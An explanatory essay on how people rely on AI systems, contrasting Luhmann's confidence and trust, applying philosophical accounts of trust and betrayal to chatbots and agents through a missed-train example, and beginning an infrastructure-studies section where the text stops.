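# How users rely on AI systems: confidence in infrastructure, trust in agents, and whom they blame for errors

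## What is the difference between confidence in a system and trust in it?

People rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system whenever they act in a way that succeeds only if the system performs as expected. A commuter who reads an AI-written answer above a page of search results relies on AI without having decided to consult it, much as people depend on the power supply without deciding to each morning. An office worker who asks an AI agent, a program that can take actions such as sending email or editing files, to arrange a week of meetings has chosen to hand over a job. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called the first attitude confidence and the second trust, and held that people explain a failure differently depending on which they had. He was writing about politicians, money and babysitters, long before such software existed, so applying his distinction to AI takes some care.

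### One error in four situations

Suppose a train leaves at 9:30, but software gives the departure time as 10:30, and a traveller who believes it misses the train. This can happen in several ways.

The traveller types the route into a search engine, meaning to open the railway's own timetable. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has written a summary that appears above the links. The summary gives the time as 10:30, and the traveller reads no further.

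Suppose instead that the traveller is in Germany and has a printed notice about a replacement service at "halb zehn", which means 9:30. A translation tool, which the traveller picked from several in an app store, translates this as "half ten", which a British reader takes to mean 10:30.

If a rail company has closed its telephone line and ticket desks and answers questions only through a chatbot on its website, a traveller uses the chatbot because there is no other way to ask the company.

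Or the traveller asks an AI agent to book the whole trip. The agent finds the train and pays for the ticket, but enters a departure time in the traveller's calendar that is an hour too late.

The traveller loses a morning to the same mistake each time. The cases differ in how the traveller came to depend on the software and, less obviously, in what kind of thing the traveller thinks it is.

### Familiarity, confidence and trust

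Keymolen (2016) notes in *Trust on the Line* that only two of the more than 50 books and 300 articles by Luhmann (1927–1998) deal wholly with trust. The first, a 1968 book, describes trust as acting as though the future were certain while knowing that it is not. This helps people cope with a future that holds more possibilities than anyone can prepare for. The second, the essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988; electronic edition 2000), distinguishes trust from familiarity and confidence.

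Confidence and trust both depend on familiarity. From birth, people draw distinctions and reuse them, and so build up a world they know their way around in. They understand even unfamiliar things only in familiar terms. Familiar things can be unsafe, and being familiar with something doesn't by itself mean expecting it to go well. Familiarity can break down quickly, and confidence or trust may suddenly collapse with it. Luhmann's example is the discovery that scientists have faked data to get a spectacular publication.

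Confidence is the normal case. People expect politicians to try to avoid war, and they expect cars to keep running and stay on the road. These expectations could be disappointed, but people disregard that possibility because failure is rare and also, Luhmann writes, "because you do not know what else to do". Otherwise they would live in permanent uncertainty. A person is in a situation of confidence when they do not consider an alternative, as when someone leaves the house unarmed every morning and never thinks of doing otherwise.

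Trust requires the person to have committed something first. Luhmann speaks of trust when someone chooses one course of action over others even though another party's conduct may disappoint them. For example, a buyer can decide whether to buy a used car that may turn out to be a "lemon", and parents can decide whether to leave their child with a babysitter or avoid the risk by staying home. Luhmann says trust can become routine, so it need not involve much deliberation each time.

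The British sociologist Anthony Giddens accepted the contrast but thought that Luhmann had tied trust too closely to conscious choice. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Giddens treats trust as a more continuous state and as a particular kind of confidence. The traveller may have compared three translation apps two years ago, kept one, and not thought about the choice since. This reliance has become confidence if trust requires considering alternatives, but it is still trust if trust can be routine. Luhmann gives no rule for deciding which it is, and people probably rely on much of the software they once chose in the same way.

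Neither word has a fixed meaning outside Luhmann's essay. Engineers often use "confidence" to mean the certainty a model assigns to its own answer. *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023), a work on deploying autonomous systems, uses it to mean an expectation based on past observation, such as expecting the ferry to be on time today because it was on time yesterday, and treats it as the main ingredient of well-placed trust. Luhmann's confidence, by contrast, is what people have when they are not looking at the evidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of how people in national security settings use AI, adopts Luhmann's distinction and treats trust as an active decision, but derives confidence from society's expectations about norms and laws. This explains where confidence comes from but omits that people with confidence don't consider alternatives, which is the feature on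 which Luhmann's account of failure depends.

### Danger, risk and the possibility of opting out

Luhmann bases the distinction between confidence and trust on another, between danger and risk. A danger is a possible harm that comes from outside, while a risk is a possible harm that results from one's own decision. The difference doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. One of his examples is the Last Judgement. In the Bible it arrives as a surprise, but in the late Middle Ages, under the influence of the confessional, people began to see it as the predictable result of their own sins.

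The same event may also be a risk to one party and a danger to another. When the rail company replaced its ticket desks with a chatbot, it took a risk with its reputation and its passengers' time. A wrong answer from the chatbot is a danger to the passengers, like a signal failure, because they had no say in the decision. Iguchi, in *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, takes the idea of an "attribution conflict" between risk and danger from Luhmann and uses it to analyse the dispute over responsibility for the nuclear accident.

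Luhmann goes too far when he writes that a person who refrains from action runs no risk. Giddens objects that inaction is often risky and that everyone faces some risks, such as ecological catastrophe, without choosing to. Luhmann concedes the point in his closing pages, where he mentions harm that follows from an omission. A traveller who refuses to use the AI agent and reads the timetable alone can misread it, and then has reason to regret refusing.

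The same object can call for confidence or trust. According to Luhmann, confidence may turn into trust when it becomes possible to avoid the relation, or when people realize that they can. Elections do this to some extent for politics, because voters who could have chosen otherwise have placed trust, at least if their party won. The change reverses when more people come to believe that voting makes no difference. Using money at all takes confidence, since nobody who takes part in an economy decides each day whether to accept coins and notes, but keeping it or investing it in one firm instead of another takes trust. A visit to the doctor can be a matter of confidence, as unavoidable dependence on the medical system, or of trust, as a risky choice of one's own.

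The four travellers can move between confidence and trust in the same way. If the search engine adds a switch that turns the summaries off, a person who knows about the switch and leaves it alone has begun to choose the summaries, which moves them towards trust. A switch buried in a menu that nobody opens changes nothing, because the shift depends on people perceiving a choice. An employer who makes everyone book through one AI agent moves people from trust to confidence, because the agent they once chose becomes part of the office infrastructure.

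People who lack trust withdraw, for example by not investing or by putting off seeing the doctor, but people who lack confidence in something unavoidable cannot. Luhmann says they can only feel unhappy and complain, and in the longer run they become alienated. A company will therefore learn very little about what people think of its compulsory chatbot by counting how many of them use it.

### What Luhmann claims about blame

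An attribution is a person's explanation of why something happened, including who was responsible. According to the essay, a disappointed person who had confidence reacts "by external attribution", which means looking for the cause outside oneself. A disappointed person who had trust will "have to consider an internal attribution and eventually regret" the choice to trust, where an internal attribution looks to one's own choice or action.

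Luhmann's claim is more cautious than the version in circulation. In Giddens's summary, a confident person blames others, while a trusting person partly accepts the blame. Luhmann does not mention blame here. He says only that the trusting person has to consider an internal explanation, which they may then reject. Even his "eventually" may mean only "possibly", as the similar German word *eventuell* does, since he uses the English word loosely elsewhere in the essay.

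"Internal" refers to the truster's decision, not to a fault inside the babysitter, the car or the software. If the AI agent enters the wrong time because of a programming error, that error is external to the traveller, whatever the traveller's attitude was. The internal part is the thought "I should not have left the booking to it". Someone can hold both explanations. The buyer of a lemon may be furious with the dealer and also regret having gone there. So the prediction is that trusters can also blame their own decision, though they need not blame the other party less. People who had only confidence lack this second explanation because they made no decision to regret.

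In the train example, this distinction predicts that the traveller who read the search summary, or who had to use the company's chatbot, will blame the search company, the railway, or the state of technology in general. The one who picked the translation tool and the one who delegated the booking will at least ask themselves whether that was wise. This is plausible, but people often have reason to defend their choices, and may prefer to blame the product.

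Luhmann writes that the distinction between confidence and trust "depends on perception and attribution". If researchers sort people into trusters and confident users by how they explain a failure, the prediction about how each group explains failures becomes true by definition. To test the prediction, researchers have to sort people beforehand, by giving them a real choice or withholding it, or by asking before anything goes wrong whether they had thought of an alternative. Luhmann was aware that his essay did not test the distinction, and remarks that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory.

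### When the possible loss exceeds the gain

Luhmann adds that trust is possible only where the possible damage is greater than the advantage sought, a condition that later writers who use the distinction tend to omit. Where the possible damage is smaller, he thinks, the decision is a rational calculation, and people go ahead because the risk stays within acceptable limits.

The calculation that he sets apart from trust is, for the American sociologist James Coleman, what trust consists of. Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compares placing trust to placing a bet. Let *P* be the probability that the other party performs, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it does not, both measured against not having trusted. Someone with no taste for risk and no aversion to it should place trust when

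*P* / (1 − *P*) > *L* / *G*.

Multiplying out gives *P* × *G* > (1 − *P*) × *L*: the expected gain must exceed the expected loss. Solving for *P* gives the break-even probability,

*P* = *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Suppose the AI agent saves the traveller a tedious hour worth £20, and a missed train costs £80 in a new ticket and lost time. Delegating breaks even if the agent gets 80 per cent of bookings right, since 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8. At 95 per cent, the traveller gains an average of £15 per booking (£19 in expected gain less £4 in expected loss). At 70 per cent, the traveller loses an average of £10 (£14 less £24) and should do the booking alone.

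Suppose the traveller uses the same agent to find a café near the station. A good suggestion is worth £5 and a bad one costs £2. The break-even accuracy falls to 2/7, about 29 per cent. Even an agent that was right half the time would be worth asking, so the traveller hardly needs to form an opinion about its reliability.

Luhmann's condition, that *L* is greater than *G*, holds exactly when the break-even probability is above one half. So in the cases he calls trust, the truster has to believe that things will more likely go well than badly. The larger *L* is relative to *G*, the stronger that belief has to be. Coleman describes a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, who had £200,000 paid to an Amsterdam shipyard on the strength of a phone call from a Norwegian shipowner, with no contract. Coleman gives no figure for what the bank stood to gain in future business. If it was £2,000,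 the manager needed to be slightly more than 99 per cent sure of the shipowner.

The arithmetic is the same on either side of one half, however. The sum for the £80 loss is as easy as the one for the £2 loss, so it is hard to see why calculation should stop and trust begin there. Coleman's remark that *P* is often the least known of the three quantities offers a partial defence. A rough guess about the agent is enough for the café, but the booking decision depends on whether the agent is right 75 or 85 times in 100. The traveller has no way of knowing that, and so has to rely on something other than calculation. Giddens probably describes this better. In his view, there is nearly always some balance between trust and the calculation of risk.

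Luhmann's condition seems to be about regret. He restates it by saying that people need trust only if a bad outcome would make them regret what they did, and a poor cup of coffee will not do that. The theory therefore doesn't predict that people will question their own choices after delegating something trivial. An experiment in which participants choose an AI helper but lose nothing when it fails meets only half of Luhmann's definition of trust.

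### Chosen or unchosen, thing or agent

Discussions of trust in technology often merge two separate questions. The first is whether the person chose to depend on the system, which determines whether Luhmann would call the attitude trust or confidence. The second is whether the person sees the system, rightly or wrongly, as a thing or as an agent, meaning something that has aims and acts on them.

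*Trust and Confidence* (Morgner, 2013) shows how the two get conflated. It describes personal trust as trust in what can have a social address, namely people and organisations, and confidence, or system trust, as trust in what cannot, such as the economy. Morgner quotes a remark that people feel angry when their car breaks down but betrayed when a friend lets them down. This distinction depends on the kind of object and not on whether anyone had a choice, since people choose their cars but do not choose every promise their friends make.

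Luhmann's own examples keep the questions apart, though he does not remark on it. Politicians are agents, and his citizens have confidence in them. A used car is a thing, and buying it takes trust (some of which, admittedly, goes to the dealer). His examples and the four travellers fill a grid:

| | Seen as a thing | Seen as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependence not chosen** (confidence) | Cars in the street, money; the AI summary above search results | Politicians who keep the peace; the rail company's chatbot |
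| **Dependence chosen** (trust) | The used car; the translation tool | The babysitter; the AI agent that books the trip |

Whether users have confidence in an AI system or trust it depends on how they see it, and users will differ. Some people treat a rail company's chatbot as a search box, while others thank it as they would a person. People can also write to a chatbot and get a reply, which they can't do with the economy, but replying doesn't make the chatbot answerable for anything.

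Luhmann's prediction is about the difference between the rows. A study that compares a compulsory website form with a freely chosen, talkative assistant changes both the row and the column, so either could explain a difference in whom people blame. The philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trusting and merely relying applies to the columns. Research on infrastructure, the systems that people seldom notice until they fail, deals mainly with the upper row.

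### Cause, blame and liability

Attribution theory is psychologists' account of how people explain failures. It goes back to Fritz Heider and Harold Kelley, and Bernard Weiner developed the form most relevant here. In *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Weiner notes that people look for causes mainly when an outcome is both bad and unexpected. For example, a driver is more likely to ask why a car would not start than why it did.

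The causes people settle on vary along three dimensions: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the actor), stability (whether it lasts) and controllability (whether someone could have changed it). A student who fails an exam may blame low aptitude (internal, stable, uncontrollable), not having studied (internal, usually unstable, controllable) or bad luck (external, unstable, uncontrollable). A cause may also be controllable only by someone else, such as noise made by the student's roommates. Weiner set out this scheme in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985) and listed intentionality and globality as possible further dimensions. By 2018 he had concluded that research supported only the original three as general properties of causes.

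Luhmann's prediction covers only locus, which is whether people attribute a failure to themselves or to something external, but other dimensions of the cause affect what they do next. Their expectations depend on stability, which is whether they think the cause will last. Someone whose invitation is turned down because the other person has flu may ask again, but will not if the reason is that the other person has married. Likewise, one traveller who missed the train may decide that language models always garble timetables, while another may decide that the fault was temporary. Both explanations are external, but only the second traveller is likely to use the tool again.

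Blame is a negative moral judgement of someone for an outcome. Weiner points out that people typically do not blame a person for what that person could not control. They feel sympathy for a student who fails for lack of aptitude and anger at a gifted student who fails without ever opening a book. The cause is internal in both cases, so people can attribute a failure to someone without blaming them. Emotions also depend on the locus of the cause. In the theories that *The Causal Influences of Attributions on Emotions* tested experimentally, guilt presupposes a cause within oneself and anger a cause outside. The regret that Luhmann expects of people who trust is milder than guilt. For example, a parent can regret hiring a babysitter who had excellent references, yet have nothing to feel guilty about.

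Legal liability, the duty to pay for or repair harm, is separate from blame. A friend who carelessly passes on the wrong train time may deserve some blame but will owe nothing, while a company may have to compensate a customer for an employee's honest mistake even if nobody is blamed for it. In the case of the AI agent, the traveller might say that a software error caused the missed train, blame the developer for releasing the agent too early, regret having used it, and expect the firm that sold the service to refund the ticket. If a survey's only question is "who is responsible?", the answers will not show which of these four reactions respondents had in mind.

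## Can software be trusted, or only relied on?

Unlike Luhmann, most philosophers who write about trust start by asking how trusting someone differs from merely depending on them, and most of them conclude that nobody can trust a machine. If they are right, the traveller who had an AI agent book a train only relied on it, and has no more reason to feel betrayed than someone whose alarm clock stopped in the night.

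### The betrayal test

The discussion builds on the distinction that Annette Baier's article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) drew between trust and mere reliance. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* explains it with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the office at five minutes to noon every day, and begins to treat this as the signal to go and teach. The lecturer is merely relying on the colleague, and may be disappointed if the colleague stays at home one day but has no complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock, the lecturer would be trusting them, and would feel betrayed if they didn't.

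Philosophers have since used betrayal as the test of trust. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes at length Katherine Hawley's example of a precious vase. A friend who carelessly breaks the vase owes its owner an apology, but demanding one from a shelf that collapsed under it would be out of place. Karen Jones applied the point to machines in 1996, in a passage that Nickel (2011) quotes in *Trust in Technological Systems*. She wrote that her old car may be reliable but is not trustworthy, because "one can only trust things that have wills".

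The argument against trusting software runs as follows:

1. Trust differs from reliance, because a breach of trust warrants a sense of betrayal, while a failure of mere reliance warrants only disappointment.
2. Only something with goodwill, with responsiveness to the people who depend on it, or with commitments can betray anyone.
3. Software has no goodwill, responsiveness or commitments.
4. So people can rely on software but cannot trust it.

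The word "warrants" matters because the argument concerns whether feeling betrayed is appropriate, not whether people feel that way. A user may feel thoroughly betrayed by a chatbot without contradicting the argument, and no survey of how people talk can refute it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports a preprint whose participants accepted talk of trusting an AI as natural, but not talk of trusting the moon or a number. Ordinary speakers evidently don't put AI in the same class as just any object, but they could still be wrong about it. The paper separates whether people treat AI as something they can trust from whether it is.

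### Goodwill, responsiveness and commitment

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Some of the recent argument about AI concerns only reliance. For example, *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends Baron's claim that a sound inductive basis is enough for trusting a system nobody can explain, against Fan's view that such opacity rules out trust. A good track record may well justify depending on a system, but it does not show that the system could betray anyone, and the extra factor matters for whether it could.

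For Baier, trust differs from reliance because it involves counting on someone's goodwill, and people feel betrayed when they discover that the goodwill was never there. Onora O'Neill's counterexample is a patient who trusts a doctor for being professional, without expecting goodwill. This slightly strengthens the case that software can be trusted, since it shows that trust doesn't require goodwill, but a professional is still someone who understands a set of standards and holds to them.

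Jones at first described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. By 2012 she had shifted to responsiveness, arguing that a person is trustworthy if they are competent in the matter at hand and would treat the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a compelling reason to do it. They must therefore be able to recognise that someone is counting on them, and roughly for what. A babysitter who stays late because the parents are stuck on a motorway meets this condition, but one who stays late to finish a film doesn't, even though the child is equally safe.

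Jones explains the value of this kind of trust by imagining a world without it. Everyone there is rational, moral and transparent to everyone else, but nobody is ever moved to act by the fact that another person is depending on them. That world would be safe, and people could predict one another well enough to rely on each other, but they could not enlist someone else's help in a plan of their own.

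Hawley's extra factor is commitment. To trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to keep it. To distrust them is to believe they have the commitment but not rely on them to keep it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Durán and Pozzi's example is a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts a physician to repair a car. Hawley's account also covers the lecturer's case, because the colleague had never undertaken to walk past at noon.

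As Nguyen notes, these accounts all allow trust in nations and corporations as well as in individual people, since nations and corporations can have commitments of their own. So the rail company in the previous section's example is something a passenger can trust, even if its chatbot isn't.

### A chatbot that apologises

People readily accept that a shelf has no goodwill or commitments. Language models are a harder case because they produce the sentences people use to express both.

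Suppose the traveller who missed the 9:30 train complains to the AI agent that entered the wrong time. The agent says it is very sorry and promises to check the operator's timetable before every future booking. The traveller has mentioned being anxious about tight connections, and from then on the agent adds a warning whenever there are fewer than ten minutes to change trains.

The apology is poor evidence of goodwill. A model trained on human writing will apologise after a complaint because people do, whether or not anything inside it resembles concern. This doesn't prove that the model lacks concern, but on Baier's account the traveller has hardly more reason to trust the agent after the apology than before.

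The warnings about tight connections come closer to what Jones requires, because a fact about the traveller's needs has made the agent more helpful. If the traveller writes that a job interview depends on the train, the agent may check the timetable twice. Whether this is responsiveness in Jones's sense depends on what it takes for the agent to treat the traveller's dependence as a *reason*. If a reliable disposition to help when given the information is enough, some software is responsive, at least for train bookings. If the agent must understand what the interview means to the traveller, or be able to see the reason and ignore it, the warnings are very weak evidence of responsiveness. I don't expect more observation of the agent's behaviour to settle this, since the disagreement is about what a reason is.

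Durán and Pozzi list several writers who think that AI systems already qualify for trust because they have a minimal kind of agency or intentionality, or bear normative commitments. On this view, software has at least some of what betrayal requires. But the less something needs in order to count as an agent, the less sense it makes to resent it when it fails.

The agent can keep its promise in one sense, if it stores the instruction and checks the timetable next time. A chatbot that begins each conversation afresh cannot do even that. But when someone makes a commitment, the other person can also hold them to it. The traveller can reproach a colleague who broke a promise, ask them to make up for it, or stop dealing with them, and any of these leaves the colleague worse off. If the traveller reproaches the agent, it just apologises again. On Hawley's account, then, the agent's promise is most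 plausibly empty, unless the company that offers the agent has given users reason to take it as the company's own commitment.

### The rope, the ground and the calendar

Nguyen accepts betrayal as the sign of trust but thinks that things other than agents can also betray us. He thinks there is another form of trust besides the one Baier, Jones and Hawley describe. To trust something to do a job in this sense is "to have an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it.

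The attitude has two layers. A person who trusts a rope is disposed to accept immediately that it will hold, and to deflect questions about whether it will. Nguyen models this on Richard Holton's account of a resolution, which combines an intention to do something with a further intention not to be talked out of it. This trust can give way, but only to stronger evidence than would normally count against a belief. It also comes in degrees and usually covers only certain functions. Nguyen is confident that the attitude exists but much less confident about these details.

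A novice climber hanging from a rope may be unable to stop worrying about it, even after reading that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners jump off repeatedly from a little above their last anchor point until falling bores them. The evidence that the rope would hold was good from the start, but with practice the climber stops thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Likewise, people walk along a pavement thinking of other things, but test each step across a muddy field full of gopher holes. They may rely on the mud to hold their full weight without trusting it. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the appointments it lists and assumes they are free when it shows nothing.

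Nguyen's best case against the standard accounts of trust involves people. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and would have rated their goodwill and responsiveness the same. The only change was that he could no longer avoid thinking about them. If that was a loss of trust, then trust must involve more than goodwill and responsiveness.

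People can have general doubts about something and still trust it in this way. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how fallible memory is, including her own, but never questions her recollection of what she had for breakfast. Many users of language models probably do the same, agreeing that chatbots make things up but copying their answers into emails without checking them.

Nguyen explains how a rope or a calendar could betray someone by comparing it to parts of the self. People feel betrayed by a failing memory or a shaking hand, although no promise was broken, because they had built it into the way they think and act and it stopped working as part of the whole. They can also feel betrayed by outside objects that they have made part of their own agency. A collapsed bookshelf is annoying, but steering that fails or a phone that scrolls at random provokes a sharper reaction. People who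 depend on a university payroll office may be furious when it makes a mistake, but they don't usually feel betrayed, because they were never close to it.

One could object that this is betrayal only as a figure of speech. Nguyen answers that even a metaphor would need explaining, since people use it after earthquakes but not when flowers fail to bloom. This is fair, but he also calls the reaction alienation, "a type (or at least close neighbor) of betrayal". If it is only a neighbour, defenders of the standard argument can keep their conclusion about trust in the full sense and accept that he has described a separate attitude. He doesn't want to replace their accounts anyway.

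A harder problem is that the two approaches classify some cases in opposite ways. In a well-known example, the people of Königsberg set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk. On Baier's account, they merely relied on him. Nguyen's account implies that they trusted him if they did this without thinking, even though Kant would not have wronged them by staying home.

On Nguyen's account, the AI agent's apology and promise matter only if they lead the traveller to stop checking its bookings. Its adaptation to the traveller matters more. Nguyen thinks people readily build smartphones into their lives because phones seem pliable, and an agent that learns someone's habits is even more pliable. He also warns that people who build technology into their lives this way hand over part of their agency without knowing who receives it. A search engine can change without its users noticing, and so can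 a language model when its developer updates it.

### The same word for opposite attitudes

Nguyen uses "trust" for something close to what Luhmann called confidence, the state of someone who expects things to go well and considers no alternative. Luhmann used "trust" for a choice made in the knowledge that it may end badly. For Nguyen, such a choice is often a sign that trust is still missing. Holton based his account partly on the trust fall, an exercise in which people let themselves drop backwards into the arms of others. This is a very clear case of trust in Luhmann's sense, but Nguyen treats it as marginal, an exercise for people who do not yet trust each other.

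| Case | In Luhmann's terms | In Nguyen's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A novice weighs the danger and commits to the rope | Trust | Reliance, not yet full trust |
| A pedestrian walks on a pavement without a thought | Confidence | Trust |
| A traveller reads the AI summary and never wonders about it | Confidence | Trust |
| A traveller chooses an AI agent, knowing it may err, and checks the ticket | Trust | Reliance without trust |

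Luhmann's confidence differs from Nguyen's trust. Confidence depends on whether a person sees an alternative, and Nguyen's trust on whether the person questions the thing's performance. A passenger who has to use the rail company's chatbot but double-checks every answer has no alternative and still questions it. Nguyen would call this distrust, and Luhmann would call it a lack of confidence in something unavoidable. The two concepts also differ when someone decides to trust a rope and then stops thinking about it. Nguyen counts this as trust that began with a decision, and Luhmann, who allowed trust to become routine, might also call it trust rather than confidence.

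Still, the differences in vocabulary are large enough to mislead. A finding that people "trust" their AI assistant could mean that they knowingly took a risk on it or that they never considered the risk. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò use the word much as Nguyen does. On their view, as Durán and Pozzi summarise it, trusting AI means relying on it without monitoring it. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also finds the classical accounts of trust, which refer to motives, difficult to apply to AI.

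### Trust in the makers

A seemingly simpler view is that trust in software is really trust in the people who made it. Sanford Goldberg argues that people can do more than merely rely on designed objects because they hold the designers to account. On this view, the betrayal someone feels when a phone fails is really directed at the manufacturer. This is compatible with both the standard argument and most ordinary talk of trusting technology.

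Nguyen gives two answers. First, makers can no longer understand or control some of their artefacts, and he mentions machine learning in particular. Second, whether to trust an object is often a separate question from whether to trust its manufacturer. For example, a climber with an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, which can't be learned from the manufacturer's good intentions.

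For language models, the first answer is weaker than it seems. A developer may be unable to explain why its model gave 10:30 as the departure time, but it chose to release a model it could not fully explain, and users can hold it to account for that choice. The second answer fits ropes better than AI services. After a rope leaves the factory, it ages in the climber's cupboard, whereas the company behind an online model keeps running and changing it. The company is therefore still involved when the user misses the train, which brings the case closer to Goldberg's view.

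Nickel objects to Goldberg's kind of view on other grounds. A driver who turns the key is relying on the ignition to fire, and the car, not Honda's employees, fires it. People can trust something only to do what they could rely on it to do, so the driver must be trusting the car. A defender of Goldberg could reply that the driver also relies on the employees to have built a car that starts. Nickel's argument shows that relying on the car differs from relying on the employees, but not that trust in the car goes beyond reliance.

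For this, Nickel needs the idea of entitlement. On his account, to trust an artefact is to believe both that depending on it is worthwhile and that one is entitled to depend on it. Someone who presses "save" at the end of a day's writing thinks the document is *supposed* to be there in the morning, because saving documents is what the program is for. If the document is gone, anger at the program is appropriate, although nobody may have had a duty to save it. A gambler who bet on heads has no similar ground for anger at a coin that lands tails, but a customer does have one when a vending machine fails to register a coin, because coins are supposed to work there. Nickel thus rejects betrayal as the test of trust. He thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the frustration people feel at honest incompetence, at their own lapses and at machines.

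Several recent writers combine trust in the system with attention to the people around it. In her doctoral thesis, *Trusting as a Moral Act* (2025), Blanco holds that trust rests on moral responsibility but can extend to AI. She treats an AI system as a socio-technical tool whose trustworthiness depends partly on what it can do and partly on how the people behind it represent its abilities. An agent that gets one booking in ten wrong might be trustworthy if its makers disclose that error rate, but untrustworthy if they advertise it as a replacement for a travel agent. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) extends trust to artefacts by analogy, as a property of a whole network in which people still play a fundamental part. *Keep Trusting* offers a more modest compromise, in which trust in AI and trust between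 people share a core but remain distinct notions.

### Is the word worth keeping for AI?

Some of this dispute is about terminology, so philosophers who practise what they call conceptual engineering ask which concept of trust would serve people best. A concept restricted to agents and a wider one are both useful, and neither is plainly better. The restricted concept reflects the fact that people often try to live up to the trust others place in them, whereas trusting a rope doesn't make it hold any better. The wider concept identifies the point at which a person stops checking and becomes exposed to whatever goes wrong next.

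The main worry about the wider concept is that people who speak of trusting AI will expect from it what they expect from a person they trust. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) objects on these grounds to the call by the European Commission's expert group for a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan thinks such language can deceive people about what the systems can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make them. A model that apologises makes this worse, since an apology normally comes from whoever is responsible.

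The narrow concept also has a drawback. If software is not the kind of thing people can trust, they can't distrust it either, only decline to rely on it. But a passenger who can reach the rail company only through a chatbot has to depend on it even while suspecting it, and "distrust" is the natural word for that. Calling a system untrustworthy may also put more pressure on its makers than calling it inaccurate, because it implies that they owe users something better.

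This is a real drawback, though perhaps smaller than it first appears. Someone who rejects talk of trusting AI can still say that the chatbot is unreliable, that they check everything it tells them, and that they distrust the company for forcing it on passengers. That covers most of what the passenger wants to say. It fits less well when a user thinks the company is honest and careful but is still wary of the product. Philosophers cannot find out by analysing the concept of trust whether the word makes users more gullible or more demanding.

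Donati rejects both the view that trust in AI is simply misplaced and attempts to extend genuine trust to it, arguing that each overlooks the moral side of people's dealings with such systems. An autonomous car that takes children to school has a moral importance that a thermostat lacks, even if neither can betray anyone. She leaves open what should replace the two views.

### Whom a let-down user may fairly resent

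A person who resents something, rather than just being annoyed by it, treats it as having wronged someone. On Baier's, Jones's and Hawley's accounts, the traveller cannot fairly resent the AI agent but may resent a company, though on different grounds. If a rail company knows that its passengers have nobody else to ask, and still tests its chatbot no more carefully, it fails in the responsiveness that Jones describes. For Hawley, whether resentment is fair depends on what the company had committed itself to. A passenger whom the company directed to the chatbot for train times has a good case for resentment. Someone who read an AI summary with a clear warning that it might be wrong has a weaker case, and may be entitled only to disappointment.

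On Goldberg's view, the makers are the direct target of resentment, but software such as the booking agent can have several makers. One firm may have built the model and another the booking service, and the idea of trusting the makers doesn't settle how to divide resentment between them. Blanco's account limits resentment to those who misrepresented what the system could do. The network that Caltagirone and colleagues describe includes more parties, with some danger that each can blame another.

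Nickel allows anger at the software itself, so whether the designer also deserves blame needs a separate argument. Writers who grant AI a minimal agency could go further and say that the traveller may resent the agent, but they would have to explain what the traveller could reasonably demand of it beyond the apology it has already produced.

On Nguyen's account, the traveller could feel something like betrayal by the agent, just as people can feel betrayed by a bad memory, and he is explicit that this is not moral criticism. He also describes a new form of gullibility, in which people build each new technology into their lives without considering what they are letting in. A traveller who never thought to question the AI summary may be guilty of this, and so have some reason for self-reproach. Luhmann expected people in that position to look for the cause outside themselves, since they had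 made no decision to regret, but if Nguyen is right, they could fairly regret that they never decided whether to rely on the summary.

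## When do people rely on AI without choosing to?

The traveller who missed the train because of an AI summary never decided to consult a language model. Sociologists of infrastructure have described how people come to depend on a technology without choosing to, and most of their account applies to AI.

### How a technology becomes infrastructure

Much of that account comes from a system that failed to become infrastructure. In the early 1990s, computer scientists built the Worm Community System for about 1,400 biologists studying a nematode worm. It combined a genetic map, research notes, a directory of scientists and a newsletter. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, describe interviews and observations with more than 100 of the biologists at 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many used the Web instead.

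Star and Ruhleder argue that whether a technology is infrastructure depends on what people are doing with it, so they ask when something is infrastructure rather than what is. A cook uses the water supply to make dinner, while a plumber works on the pipes themselves. Similarly, the language model behind a search summary is in the background for a traveller checking train times, but not for the engineer trying to make it quote timetables correctly.

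They list eight features of infrastructure, which the table applies to AI.

| Feature | Meaning | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other tools and arrangements | Suggested replies in an email program |
| Transparency | People need not set it up for each task | A phone keyboard that finishes sentences |
| Reach | It extends beyond one event or place | One model that works behind many apps |
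| Learned as part of membership | Newcomers pick it up when they join a group | A recruit finds that AI takes the minutes of every meeting |
| Links with conventions | It shapes a group's habits, and they shape it | Colleagues write longer reports because they expect readers to have AI condense them |
| Embodiment of standards | It plugs into other systems in a standard way | Office software that calls a model through a common interface |
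| Installed base | It builds on what is already there | A summary on the search page people already use |
| Visible on breakdown | People notice it when it stops working | An outage that leaves the meeting without minutes |

The last feature applies only partly to AI. Users notice an outage at once, but a summary with the wrong departure time looks the same as one with the right time.

### AI inside products people already use

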